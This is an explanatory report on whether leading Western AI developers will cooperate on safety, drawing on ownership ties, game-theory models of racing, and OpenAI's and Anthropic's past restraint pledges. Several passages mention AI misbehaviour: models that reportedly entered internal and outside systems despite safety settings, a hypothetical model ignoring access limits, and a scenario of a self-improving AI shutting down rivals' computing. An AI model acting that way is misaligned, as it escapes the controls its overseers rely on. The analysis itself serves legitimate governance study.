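# Will the leading Western AI developers cooperate as their systems grow more capable?

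## Who the leading Western developers are and what cooperation could mean

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Five lead the field in the United States and allied democracies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are some way behind. The five compete for customers, engineers, chips and capital. They also share problems that none can solve alone, such as criminals who switch to another company's model after one company bans them. Cooperation between them could range from an email about a hacker to a joint promise to hold back more powerful models for a time.

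### The companies and the ties between them

In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagship models within ten days. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a round-up of the vendors' own announcements, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Google completed its Gemini 4 family with Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon between 10 and 18 November. Anthropic cut its price for a million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) from $10 to $8 for input and from $50 to $40 for output. OpenAI then launched Astra at the same prices. TecAdmin's list for the month includes no releases from Meta or from xAI, the maker of Grok.

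OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges a company to pursue a stated mission as well as profit. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's whole board and can replace any director, although it held only 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed. Investors put in about $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). That was the first part of a round for which OpenAI had sought at least $30 billion before lowering its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. It has also postponed its stock-market listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

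Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it too is a public benefit corporation. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes an unusual division of power. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. The seven founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November at an offering price of $83 a share, and *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion.

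On paper, then, both companies could accept a costly slowdown over their investors' objections. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic has said it needs to concentrate control in fewer hands to reduce AI's risks. The protection from investor pressure is probably weaker at OpenAI, because the foundation that controls it has much to lose if the share price falls. The foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Neither company can ignore investors for long while it needs so much of their money.

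Google belongs to Alphabet, a listed company. Meta is also listed, but its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the votes. Both Google and Meta can draw on large advertising profits. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, and some sources now call it SpaceXAI. Humain, a Saudi AI company, invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026, and Nairametrics expected that stake to turn into SpaceX shares.

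These rivals also own, finance and supply one another, and the table sets out the main ties. The least certain figure is Amazon's share of OpenAI, which Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* took from a Financial Times report, though OpenAI announced the investment itself in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). According to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), Microsoft's share of OpenAI was about 27% after the restructuring and has slipped since, for reasons Microsoft did not give. The SpaceX entry covers a series of agreements from May to October 2026 for the use of Nvidia processors, described in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026).

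| Company | Stake in OpenAI | Stake in Anthropic | Computing it sells to them | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 24% (September 2026) | Bought shares in a private sale alongside the listing | A further $250 billion to OpenAI, agreed in 2025; $44.9 billion to Anthropic | Infobae, Lichtenberg, Hindustan Times |
| Amazon | About 5% | 14.6%, without votes | At least $110 billion to Anthropic by 2036 | Insider Monkey, Lichtenberg |
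| Google | – | 13.4%, without votes | At least $121.3 billion to Anthropic by 2033 | Lichtenberg |
| Nvidia | Invested $30 billion in February 2026 | Bought shares in the same private sale | Makes chips that both use | OpenAI, Lichtenberg, UA.News |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | – | – | Up to $120.5 billion to Anthropic through 2029 | UA.News |

An investor that owns part of two rivals loses less when one takes customers from the other, so shared ownership could in principle reduce competition between them. There are reasons to expect little effect here. Amazon and Google cannot vote their Anthropic shares. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (2026), the technology commentator Siegler reads such stakes as hedges, which pay off if the investor's own AI work falls behind. Investors that sell cloud computing also earn more when developers use more of it. Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI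 in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, as Bishop reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026). Such a company may well want less conflict between the developers it serves, but it has little commercial reason to want them to train fewer models.

These ties also create friction. Cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and through them Amazon, Google and Microsoft can see its prices and terms while selling competing models. Lichtenberg reported that Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these deals when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said the ownership stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. The ties don't amount to cooperation on safety, since a company can rent chips from a rival without telling it about a dangerous flaw in its model.

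### Four levels of cooperation

Cooperation on safety requires that companies choose to act together and that each gives up some information, secrecy, freedom to decide, or speed that it could have kept. It has four levels, each usually requiring companies to give up more than the one before.

The easiest form of cooperation is sharing information about threats. One such threat is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. If Anthropic noticed thousands of new accounts systematically questioning Claude and saving the answers for this purpose, it could close the accounts and send the pattern (the timing, payment details and style of question) to OpenAI and Google, which could then search their own records. Anthropic would lose almost nothing by warning them and could hope for similar warnings in return. Companies will be less willing to share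 a warning that would reveal an embarrassing failure of their own.

At the next level, companies test each other's models. OpenAI might give Anthropic's researchers access to a model with some of its usual filters off, so that they can try to make it plan a cyberattack or deceive a user, and Anthropic would do the same for OpenAI. Outsiders may catch faults that the builders have stopped noticing. But each company shows its weak points to a competitor. The testers also collect the model's outputs, which can be used to train another model through distillation, so the companies need rules about what each may keep.

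Common standards that someone checks are a bigger commitment, because a company gives up some of its freedom to decide when a model is ready. For example, the developers could agree that none of them will release a model until an outside assessor has confirmed that it will not help a novice make a biological weapon. Without the assessor, each company would only be making its own promise. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but they had not agreed on key questions when Inc. Russia described the plan, citing a report by The Information. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, oppose rules of this kind, arguing that they would mainly protect the current leaders from competition.

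At the most demanding level of cooperation, companies jointly limit the pace of development. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. In a coordinated slowdown, several companies accept a delay or limit on condition that the others do too. For example, five developers might agree that none will start a training run above a certain size for six months, and that all are free again if one of them breaks the agreement. This level also carries the most legal risk under antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that harm competition.

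Anthropic's finances give some idea of what a slowdown could cost a developer. Forlini (2026) reported that the company plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity, and many of the agreements behind that plan require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. According to Hindustan Times, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company could go bankrupt if it planned for tenfold annual growth and grew only fivefold. A slowdown would cost less than the full sum, because a company that limits training can still sell its existing models and use the freed chips to serve customers. UA.News reported that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in more than $2 for every dollar it spent on computing. Losing the growth that its investors and lenders expect from better models would be harder to absorb.

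The order is only rough, because a standard can burden a company more than a short slowdown would, or not at all, depending on how strict it is. Companies don't have to start at the bottom, but they would find it hard to trust each other to keep to a limit on pace if they had never tested each other's models or let an assessor in.

Companies can also appear to cooperate when they are following the same law or responding to the same market. If a state orders every frontier developer to publish a safety plan, they will all publish one without having agreed on anything with each other. A government can even take a model off the market. Inc. Russia reported that in June 2026 the US government placed export restrictions on Anthropic over possible vulnerabilities in its Fable model, and that Anthropic temporarily closed access to it. The matching prices of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are not in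 themselves evidence of an agreement, since sellers who read each other's price lists can be expected to set similar prices.

The other is a unilateral slowdown, a delay or pause that one company adopts without waiting for its rivals. Suppose a developer finds in testing that its new model ignores limits on what it may access, and delays the release by two months. Its rivals have promised nothing and may spend those months catching up. They might also follow the example, which could lead to cooperation, but cooperation starts only when at least one company makes its restraint depend on another's. A delayed release may not slow development, since the company can keep training the model and using it internally.

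### Recursive self-improvement and the value of a lead

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Much of the work of building a model is writing code, designing experiments and interpreting results. When a model can do part of that work, the next model arrives sooner or is better, and can do more of the work. People may still choose the goals and check the results. The process can also run into limits that more capable models can't quickly remove, such as the supply of chips and the weeks a large training run takes.

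Self-improvement could make the same lead in time a much larger lead in capability, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other, and capability, measured on a single scale, doubles every year. The leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(3/12), or about 1.19. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to one month, the same three-month lead becomes a factor of 2^3, or eight. The leader could lengthen its lead by keeping its best model for its own research, while distillation or departing staff could shorten it.

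Such a gap is very valuable. According to Inc. Russia, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described an extreme case to his staff in 2026, when he outlined three ways control over advanced AI might develop. The first was an international inspectorate like the one for atomic energy, and the second was a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. In the third, a single developer's self-improving AI gives it so much economic power that it stops supplying computing to everyone else, or even shuts down its rivals' computing. He reportedly included the third for completeness. A mild commercial version of part of that scenario already exists, since Anthropic rents computing from companies that compete with it and has warned its investors that cloud providers may put their own needs first.

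The lead also becomes more dangerous, both to the leader and to others. A faster loop leaves less time to test each model before it helps build the next. People see a smaller share of the work, and a fault they miss in one model can pass to its successors. Developers do not fully control even today's models. According to the same account of The Information's reporting, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have entered internal and outside systems despite their safety settings. A company that stops to fix such a fault loses time when time is most valuable.

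As AI systems grow more capable, the potential rewards increase, which encourages companies to work secretly and quickly. The danger also increases, giving each company more reason to care how carefully the others work, and so to value a warning, an outside test or a shared limit. Altman complained to his staff that there are few proposals for a speed limit on AI and almost none that would work, and added that OpenAI cannot at present risk falling behind its rivals. It is unclear whether growing capability will move these companies up or down the four levels of cooperation.

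## A model of the race and the conditions under which rivals cooperate

A developer that spends more time on safety gives its rivals more time to overtake it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present a small mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. They wrote the paper for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, long before today's companies led the field, and economists still cite and challenge it.

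### How the model works

In the model, several teams compete to build a very powerful AI system first. Each team has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's system matters. It works safely with probability s, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

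For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3. It loses to a weaker team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.4. The chance of disaster is then 70%, although it would have been 40% if the stronger team had won.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. A company can have enmity without disliking its rivals, for example because coming second would bankrupt it.

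Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

### Two teams that know each other's capability

Suppose there are two teams, and the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by D. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below s − D. The laggard then wins, and its expected payoff is about s − D, the probability that its system works. If it stays behind, the leader's system works with probability s and is worth 1 − e to the laggard, which makes an expected payoff of s(1 − e). The laggard therefore stays behind as long as

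s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants s to be as high as possible, because a safer system is more likely to work. If it goes above D/e, the laggard will overtake it. Its best choice is therefore D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1, which is also the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.1 it produces these results:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (D/e) | Chance of disaster | Laggard's payoff if it stays behind | Laggard's payoff if it overtakes |
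| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last two columns match in every row, so the leader is as safe as it can be without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety from 0.2 to 0.3 in the middle row, the laggard would get 0.15 by staying behind and 0.2 by overtaking, so it would overtake.

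In this model, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.2 improves safety as much as making the lead five times as long. Lower enmity helps even without an agreement, because a trailing developer that minds losing less has less reason to cut corners. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims.

In the middle row, the leader expects a payoff of 0.2 and the laggard 0.1. If both promised complete safety, the leader would still win, and their payoffs would rise fivefold, to 1 and 0.5. But the laggard could then break its promise, cut its safety to just under 0.9 and win, for a payoff of nearly 0.9. The leader has no such reason to cheat, since it wins anyway, so in this model the main risk to the agreement comes from the laggard.

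### More teams, more information and more reward for skill

In the full model, each team draws its capability at random from between 0 and a number μ. When μ is large, differences in skill are large compared with anything a team could gain by skimping on safety. A larger μ lowers the risk in every version of the model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that firms probably give up a smaller proportion of their score to reach a given level of safety when μ is larger. When μ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. Developers can't do much about μ, which depends mainly on the technology, although they could favour lines of research in which recklessness brings little reward.

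The effects of numbers and information are less simple. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when μ = 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the danger rises because the top two of five are likely to be closer in capability than two teams on their own, and a small lead leaves little room for safety. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is unlikely to be weak.

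Information also tends to increase the danger, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut back on safety to stay in front. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ of 0.5, the risk is 67% when teams know everyone's capability and 78% when they know only their own.

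This appears to count against outside testing and other forms of openness between rivals. However, the teams in this model choose their level of safety only once and cannot respond to each other. Armstrong and his co-authors add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether rivals can keep an agreement depends on what each gains by breaking it. Suppose companies A and B can each either be careful or race. The table gives invented payoffs for A in two games, and B's are the mirror image.

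| What the companies do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both are careful (a) | 3 | 3 |
| A is careful, B races (b) | 0 | 0 |
| A races, B is careful (c) | 4 | 2 |
| Both race (d) | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. Trust doesn't help, because a company that is certain its rival will hold back gets its highest payoff by racing.

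The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. Here A does better by being careful if B is careful (a payoff of 3 rather than 2) and by racing if B races (1 rather than 0). Both can be careful, with no reason to cheat, if each is sure the other will be, but without that assurance both may race, although both would prefer that neither did.

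The columns differ only in the payoff from racing alone. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, relates that payoff to the probability of doom, P. If both sides pause, each gets 0. A side that builds powerful AI alone gets a prize W if the system is under control and a loss D (here the loss from doom, not a lead) if it is not. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − P)W − PD, which is worse than pausing together when P is greater than W/(W + D). According to the essay, the race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if they are equally large.

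How bad it is to lose to a rival doesn't affect the threshold, because nobody loses to a rival when both sides pause or when only one's own side builds. But it does affect how confident a company must be that the other side will pause. Suppose W = 1, D = 9 and the chance of doom is 20%, with each side equally likely to win if both build. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a company should pause only if it thinks the other side is at least 44% likely to pause too. If the company values a rival's safe victory at 0, the same as a joint pause, 29% is enough. Reducing enmity therefore lowers the trust needed to pause, even where it can't change the type of game.

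Some executives have described stag-hunt preferences. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). He said "I think so". Amodei agreed that he would prefer a pause on those terms, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These statements are weak evidence of such preferences, because someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also want competitors to believe that he would stop if they did.

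### Five conditions that favour cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, work out when it is rational for a company to cooperate. The three were then at OpenAI. By cooperation they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety in the expectation that others will too, so companies that cooperate can still compete on everything else. If A thinks that B will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

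pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d,

where the letters are the four payoffs in the table. In the prisoner's dilemma column this becomes 3p > 3p + 1, which is never true. In the stag hunt it becomes 3p > p + 1, so A should cooperate if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to. Askell and her co-authors draw five conditions from the inequality, and the stag-hunt numbers show how each one works.

| Condition | What makes A more willing to cooperate | Change to the stag hunt | Trust A then needs |
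| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High trust | B seems more likely to cooperate | p rises | 50%, as before |
| Shared upside | Being careful together is worth more | a rises from 3 to 4 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs less | b rises from 0 to 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone gains less | c falls from 2 to 1 | 33% |
| Shared downside | Racing together is worse | d falls from 1 to 0.5 | 33% |

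High trust means a company expects others to do their part. It can come from a record of kept promises, or from outsiders, such as embedded evaluators, who can see what a company is doing. Trust and distrust can each be self-reinforcing, because a company that visibly trusts its rival gives the rival a reason to trust it back, and visible distrust does the opposite.

Shared upside is what the companies gain when all of them are careful. For example, being careful brings in revenue if customers pay more for AI systems they can rely on. Exposure is what a company stands to lose when it holds back and its rival does not. Exposure is low for a company that can catch up later and high for one that would lose its customers and funding in the meantime.

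Advantage is the reward for racing while others hold back. Fines, liability for accidents and customers who refuse unsafe products can all reduce it. Close competition increases it, because a small gain in speed may put a company in front. Shared downside is the damage when everyone races, such as an accident that brings heavy regulation on the whole industry. It encourages companies to cooperate only if they recognise it in advance.

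Real companies deal with each other repeatedly. If A exploits B this year, B can retaliate next year, which makes racing alone less attractive. The prospect of future cooperation also makes cooperating now more worthwhile. A repeated prisoner's dilemma can therefore resemble a stag hunt, and Askell and colleagues expect one-shot examples to make cooperation look harder than it is. But they also warn that very rapid AI progress could make the race more like a single round. A company that expects a decisive lead within months has little to fear from retaliation next year.

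The inequality also assumes that each side can tell what the other has done. In practice, companies may disagree about whether a delayed test or a weakened filter breaks an agreement, and some may underinvest in safety without meaning to.

### When second place is worth having

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race with a single winner, which is always the team with the highest score. In the present market, however, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell leading models at the same time, and customers can switch when a better one appears. Askell and her co-authors note that late entrants to a market often do better than the first, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If being first brings little advantage, developers have less reason to neglect safety.

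*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models a race between countries in which victory is uncertain. The front-runner's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead, and σ measures the role of luck. The more luck matters, the less a player gains by giving up safety. In the paper's main example, a racer drops to a safety level of 0.85 while its rival pauses at 1. If the two are otherwise equal, the formula gives the racer an 82% chance of winning when σ = 0.1 and a 57% chance when σ = 0.5.

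The most detailed version for companies is *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University. In its model, three laboratories each choose how much of their computing to spend on making their AI more capable. A disaster at any of them wipes out the future profits of all three. A head start improves a laboratory's odds of leading the market, but one that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals still wins only 55% of the time.

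Gan then asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. He measures danger as the cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of disaster added up over time. Under a common rule for all three, the answer is 0.25 percentage points, the monthly cost of waiting for profits. A laboratory that chooses for itself demands

Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.3%.

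N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly cost of waiting. This cost counts three times because each laboratory considers only its own third of the danger that its speed adds. The second term is the reward for taking the lead from the others, where κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Almost all of the 8.3% comes from this term, so in Gan's calculation competition for the lead matters far more than impatience.

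In Gan's model, laboratories that race take 18 months to get from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs rather than findings, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The common rule also nearly halts capability research, leaving it only 0.06% of computing. If the rule may delay the result by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

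The model's comparisons between cases are more useful than its exact probabilities. If only one laboratory adopts the research share set by the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that a rule for all three would bring. A slight slowdown by one laboratory can make the others speed up if the prize for leading is small compared with what each company keeps whether or not it leads. Gan also finds, like Armstrong and his co-authors, that risk rises with the number of competitors. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two, 75% with three and 81% with four.

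Gan's game also includes an unusual remedy, in which every laboratory publishes its capability research immediately. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. He points out that in practice laboratories publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### A race without a finishing line

Askell and her co-authors suggest that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead but never reach a finish line. In such a race, a company can change its speed when it sees what its rival is doing, which the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can't do.

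*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose, at every moment, a speed between 0 and 1 at which to advance their capability. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms are "pacing" when their capabilities stay level with safety knowledge. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

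In the simplest case, the rate of disaster is the same wherever capability exceeds safety. This rate has two cut-offs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which equal 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. Below 0.5, the firms race and cannot sustain a permanent agreement to pace. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other, as in a stag hunt played over time. Above 1, pacing is stable and unrestrained racing is not, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

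Faster safety research makes cooperation easier in this model because firms that keep pace with safety give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cut-offs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing becomes possible at a much lower level of risk.

Stronger rivalry can also give the firms more reason to cooperate. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, so that each firm's progress hurts the other more, the lower cut-off falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The firms then profit little when both race, so they have more to gain from a joint slowdown. In *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams cannot make their restraint depend on anyone else's, enmity only adds to the danger. Commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore give them a reason to agree to a slowdown, if each could see whether the other was keeping its word.

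The firms need to see each other's progress quickly. If they hide new models for six months before release and g = 0.5, a firm that secretly goes at full speed gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing breaks down at middling levels of risk once the delay is long enough, but at high levels it continues however long the delay is. Openness is therefore valuable in this model because it lets firms respond to each other, whereas in the 2013 model teams only learned from it how much safety they had to give up.

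Greater openness between rivals can still make cooperation harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that cannot start again once they stop. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if the other does, but would rather stop second. If a firm has little trust that its rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection can then make stopping at once unstable at first, because a firm may prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. Stopping at once becomes stable again when detection is fast enough.

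### When nobody knows the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are. Real developers don't know this, and their estimates differ. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Amodei and Musk have each put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, while Altman has called it "not zero" and Hassabis thinks it is probably non-negligible. These estimates are subjective, and so is any judgement of how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be.

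Such disagreement could prevent cooperation even between companies that would both honour an agreement if they saw the danger the same way. Suppose the race becomes a stag hunt for a company that puts the risk above 10%, and one company puts it at 20% and another at 5%. The first would pause if it could count on the second to do the same. The second prefers to build whatever the first does, so the first builds too. The same problem arises if each company believes that its own models are safe and only its rivals' are dangerous. In such cases, shared evidence about the risk may help cooperation more than a promise would.

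A common rule also brings a smaller gain when racing is less risky. When Gan starts from a 25% chance that racing ends in catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a gain of 21 percentage points compared with 69 in his main case. Models also often assume that safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the same rate for both players and leaves their choice of safety spending to later work. Such a model cannot show whether companies would use a slowdown to make their systems safer.

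Companies that fully understand the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most human work) might still race to build it. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Once the market is large enough, they race even though they expect building AGI to leave them worse off. Splitting the same resources among more firms also shifts spending from safety to speed.

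All of these models assume that people calculate which choice serves them best. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put pairs of volunteers in a simple race in which they chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when it would end. Appetite for risk did not fully explain their unsafe choices; early choices, the other player's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also played a part. The volunteers were not running companies and could not cause a real disaster, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a developer would cut corners. But if early choices tend to shape later ones, promises that companies make before a race becomes close may be worth more than promises they make afterwards.

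## Promises made in advance: OpenAI's pledge to assist a rival and Anthropic's pledge to pause

OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to hold back in certain circumstances, years before the race between them became close. In 2018, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with a careful rival that was about to build AGI first. In 2023, Anthropic pledged to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026, and two months later OpenAI published new principles that reportedly omit its promise.

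### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI made its promise in its Charter, a statement of principles. The company feared that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a suitable project that came close to AGI first. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

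In the two-team model of the race, the leader could take every precaution if the trailing team had reliably promised to drop out. OpenAI therefore made the right kind of promise, but it left most of the terms unspecified.

| Part of the promise | What OpenAI wrote | What it left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rival | A "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" | Whose values count, and how to judge a project's safety |
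| The trigger | The project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, typically with a better-than-even chance of success within two years | Who estimates the chance, and what happens if OpenAI's own chance is similar |
| The response | Stop competing and start assisting | Whether OpenAI would stop selling products or training models, and whether it would hand over chips, staff or research |
| The decision | Specifics worked out in "case-by-case agreements" | Who at OpenAI decides, and who could object if it did nothing |

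Suppose OpenAI gave Anthropic a 55% chance of building AGI within two years and gave itself 60%. Anthropic would meet the Charter's typical condition for assistance, but OpenAI could answer that it expected to get there first and so had no obligation to help. Companies that release comparable models within days of each other will often be in that position. The Charter also leaves the judgement to OpenAI, which would lose the most by acting on it.

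To reassure the public, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cited the clause, along with a cap on investors' returns, as evidence that the company's structure gave it good incentives. OpenAI abolished the cap when it restructured in 2025. In April 2026 it published a new set of principles under Altman's name (Altman, *Our principles*, 2026). Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. Yet the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with the clause intact. OpenAI seems to have let the promise lapse without formally withdrawing it.

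There is a principled argument for letting the assist clause lapse. In a post on his personal blog, quoted by Euronews, Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said the remedy was to share the technology widely so that nobody held the ring. The clause would do nearly the opposite by putting OpenAI's resources behind a single leading project. But the change also frees OpenAI from a promise that would be ruinously expensive to keep.

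There is no public sign that OpenAI ever invoked the clause. An essay summarised in Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* argues that Anthropic, with its safety-focused culture, is the kind of project OpenAI had in mind, and that OpenAI should concede the race to it. Even if it is, Anthropic would also have to be closer to AGI than OpenAI, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

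### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was much more specific. It sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and a model that reached a certain level of capability had to have the matching safeguards. For example, a model that could help people with modest resources make a biological weapon would need filters to block dangerous answers and better protection against theft. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026), said this could require Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

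Anthropic promised to slow down unilaterally, but it hoped the promise would lead to cooperation. Anthropic (2026) later said it had wanted to start a "race to the top" in which companies copied each other's safeguards. It had also hoped that reaching a danger threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic's policy partly worked. Anthropic says it pushed the company to develop better filters for chemical and biological weapons, and the company activated the third level of safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and some companies later added such filters. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such policies. The timing suggests that Anthropic's example mattered, although all three companies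 were under the same public pressure to explain how they would manage dangerous models.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way such imitation happens. He asks recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own methods, but safety could plausibly help a company compete in this way.

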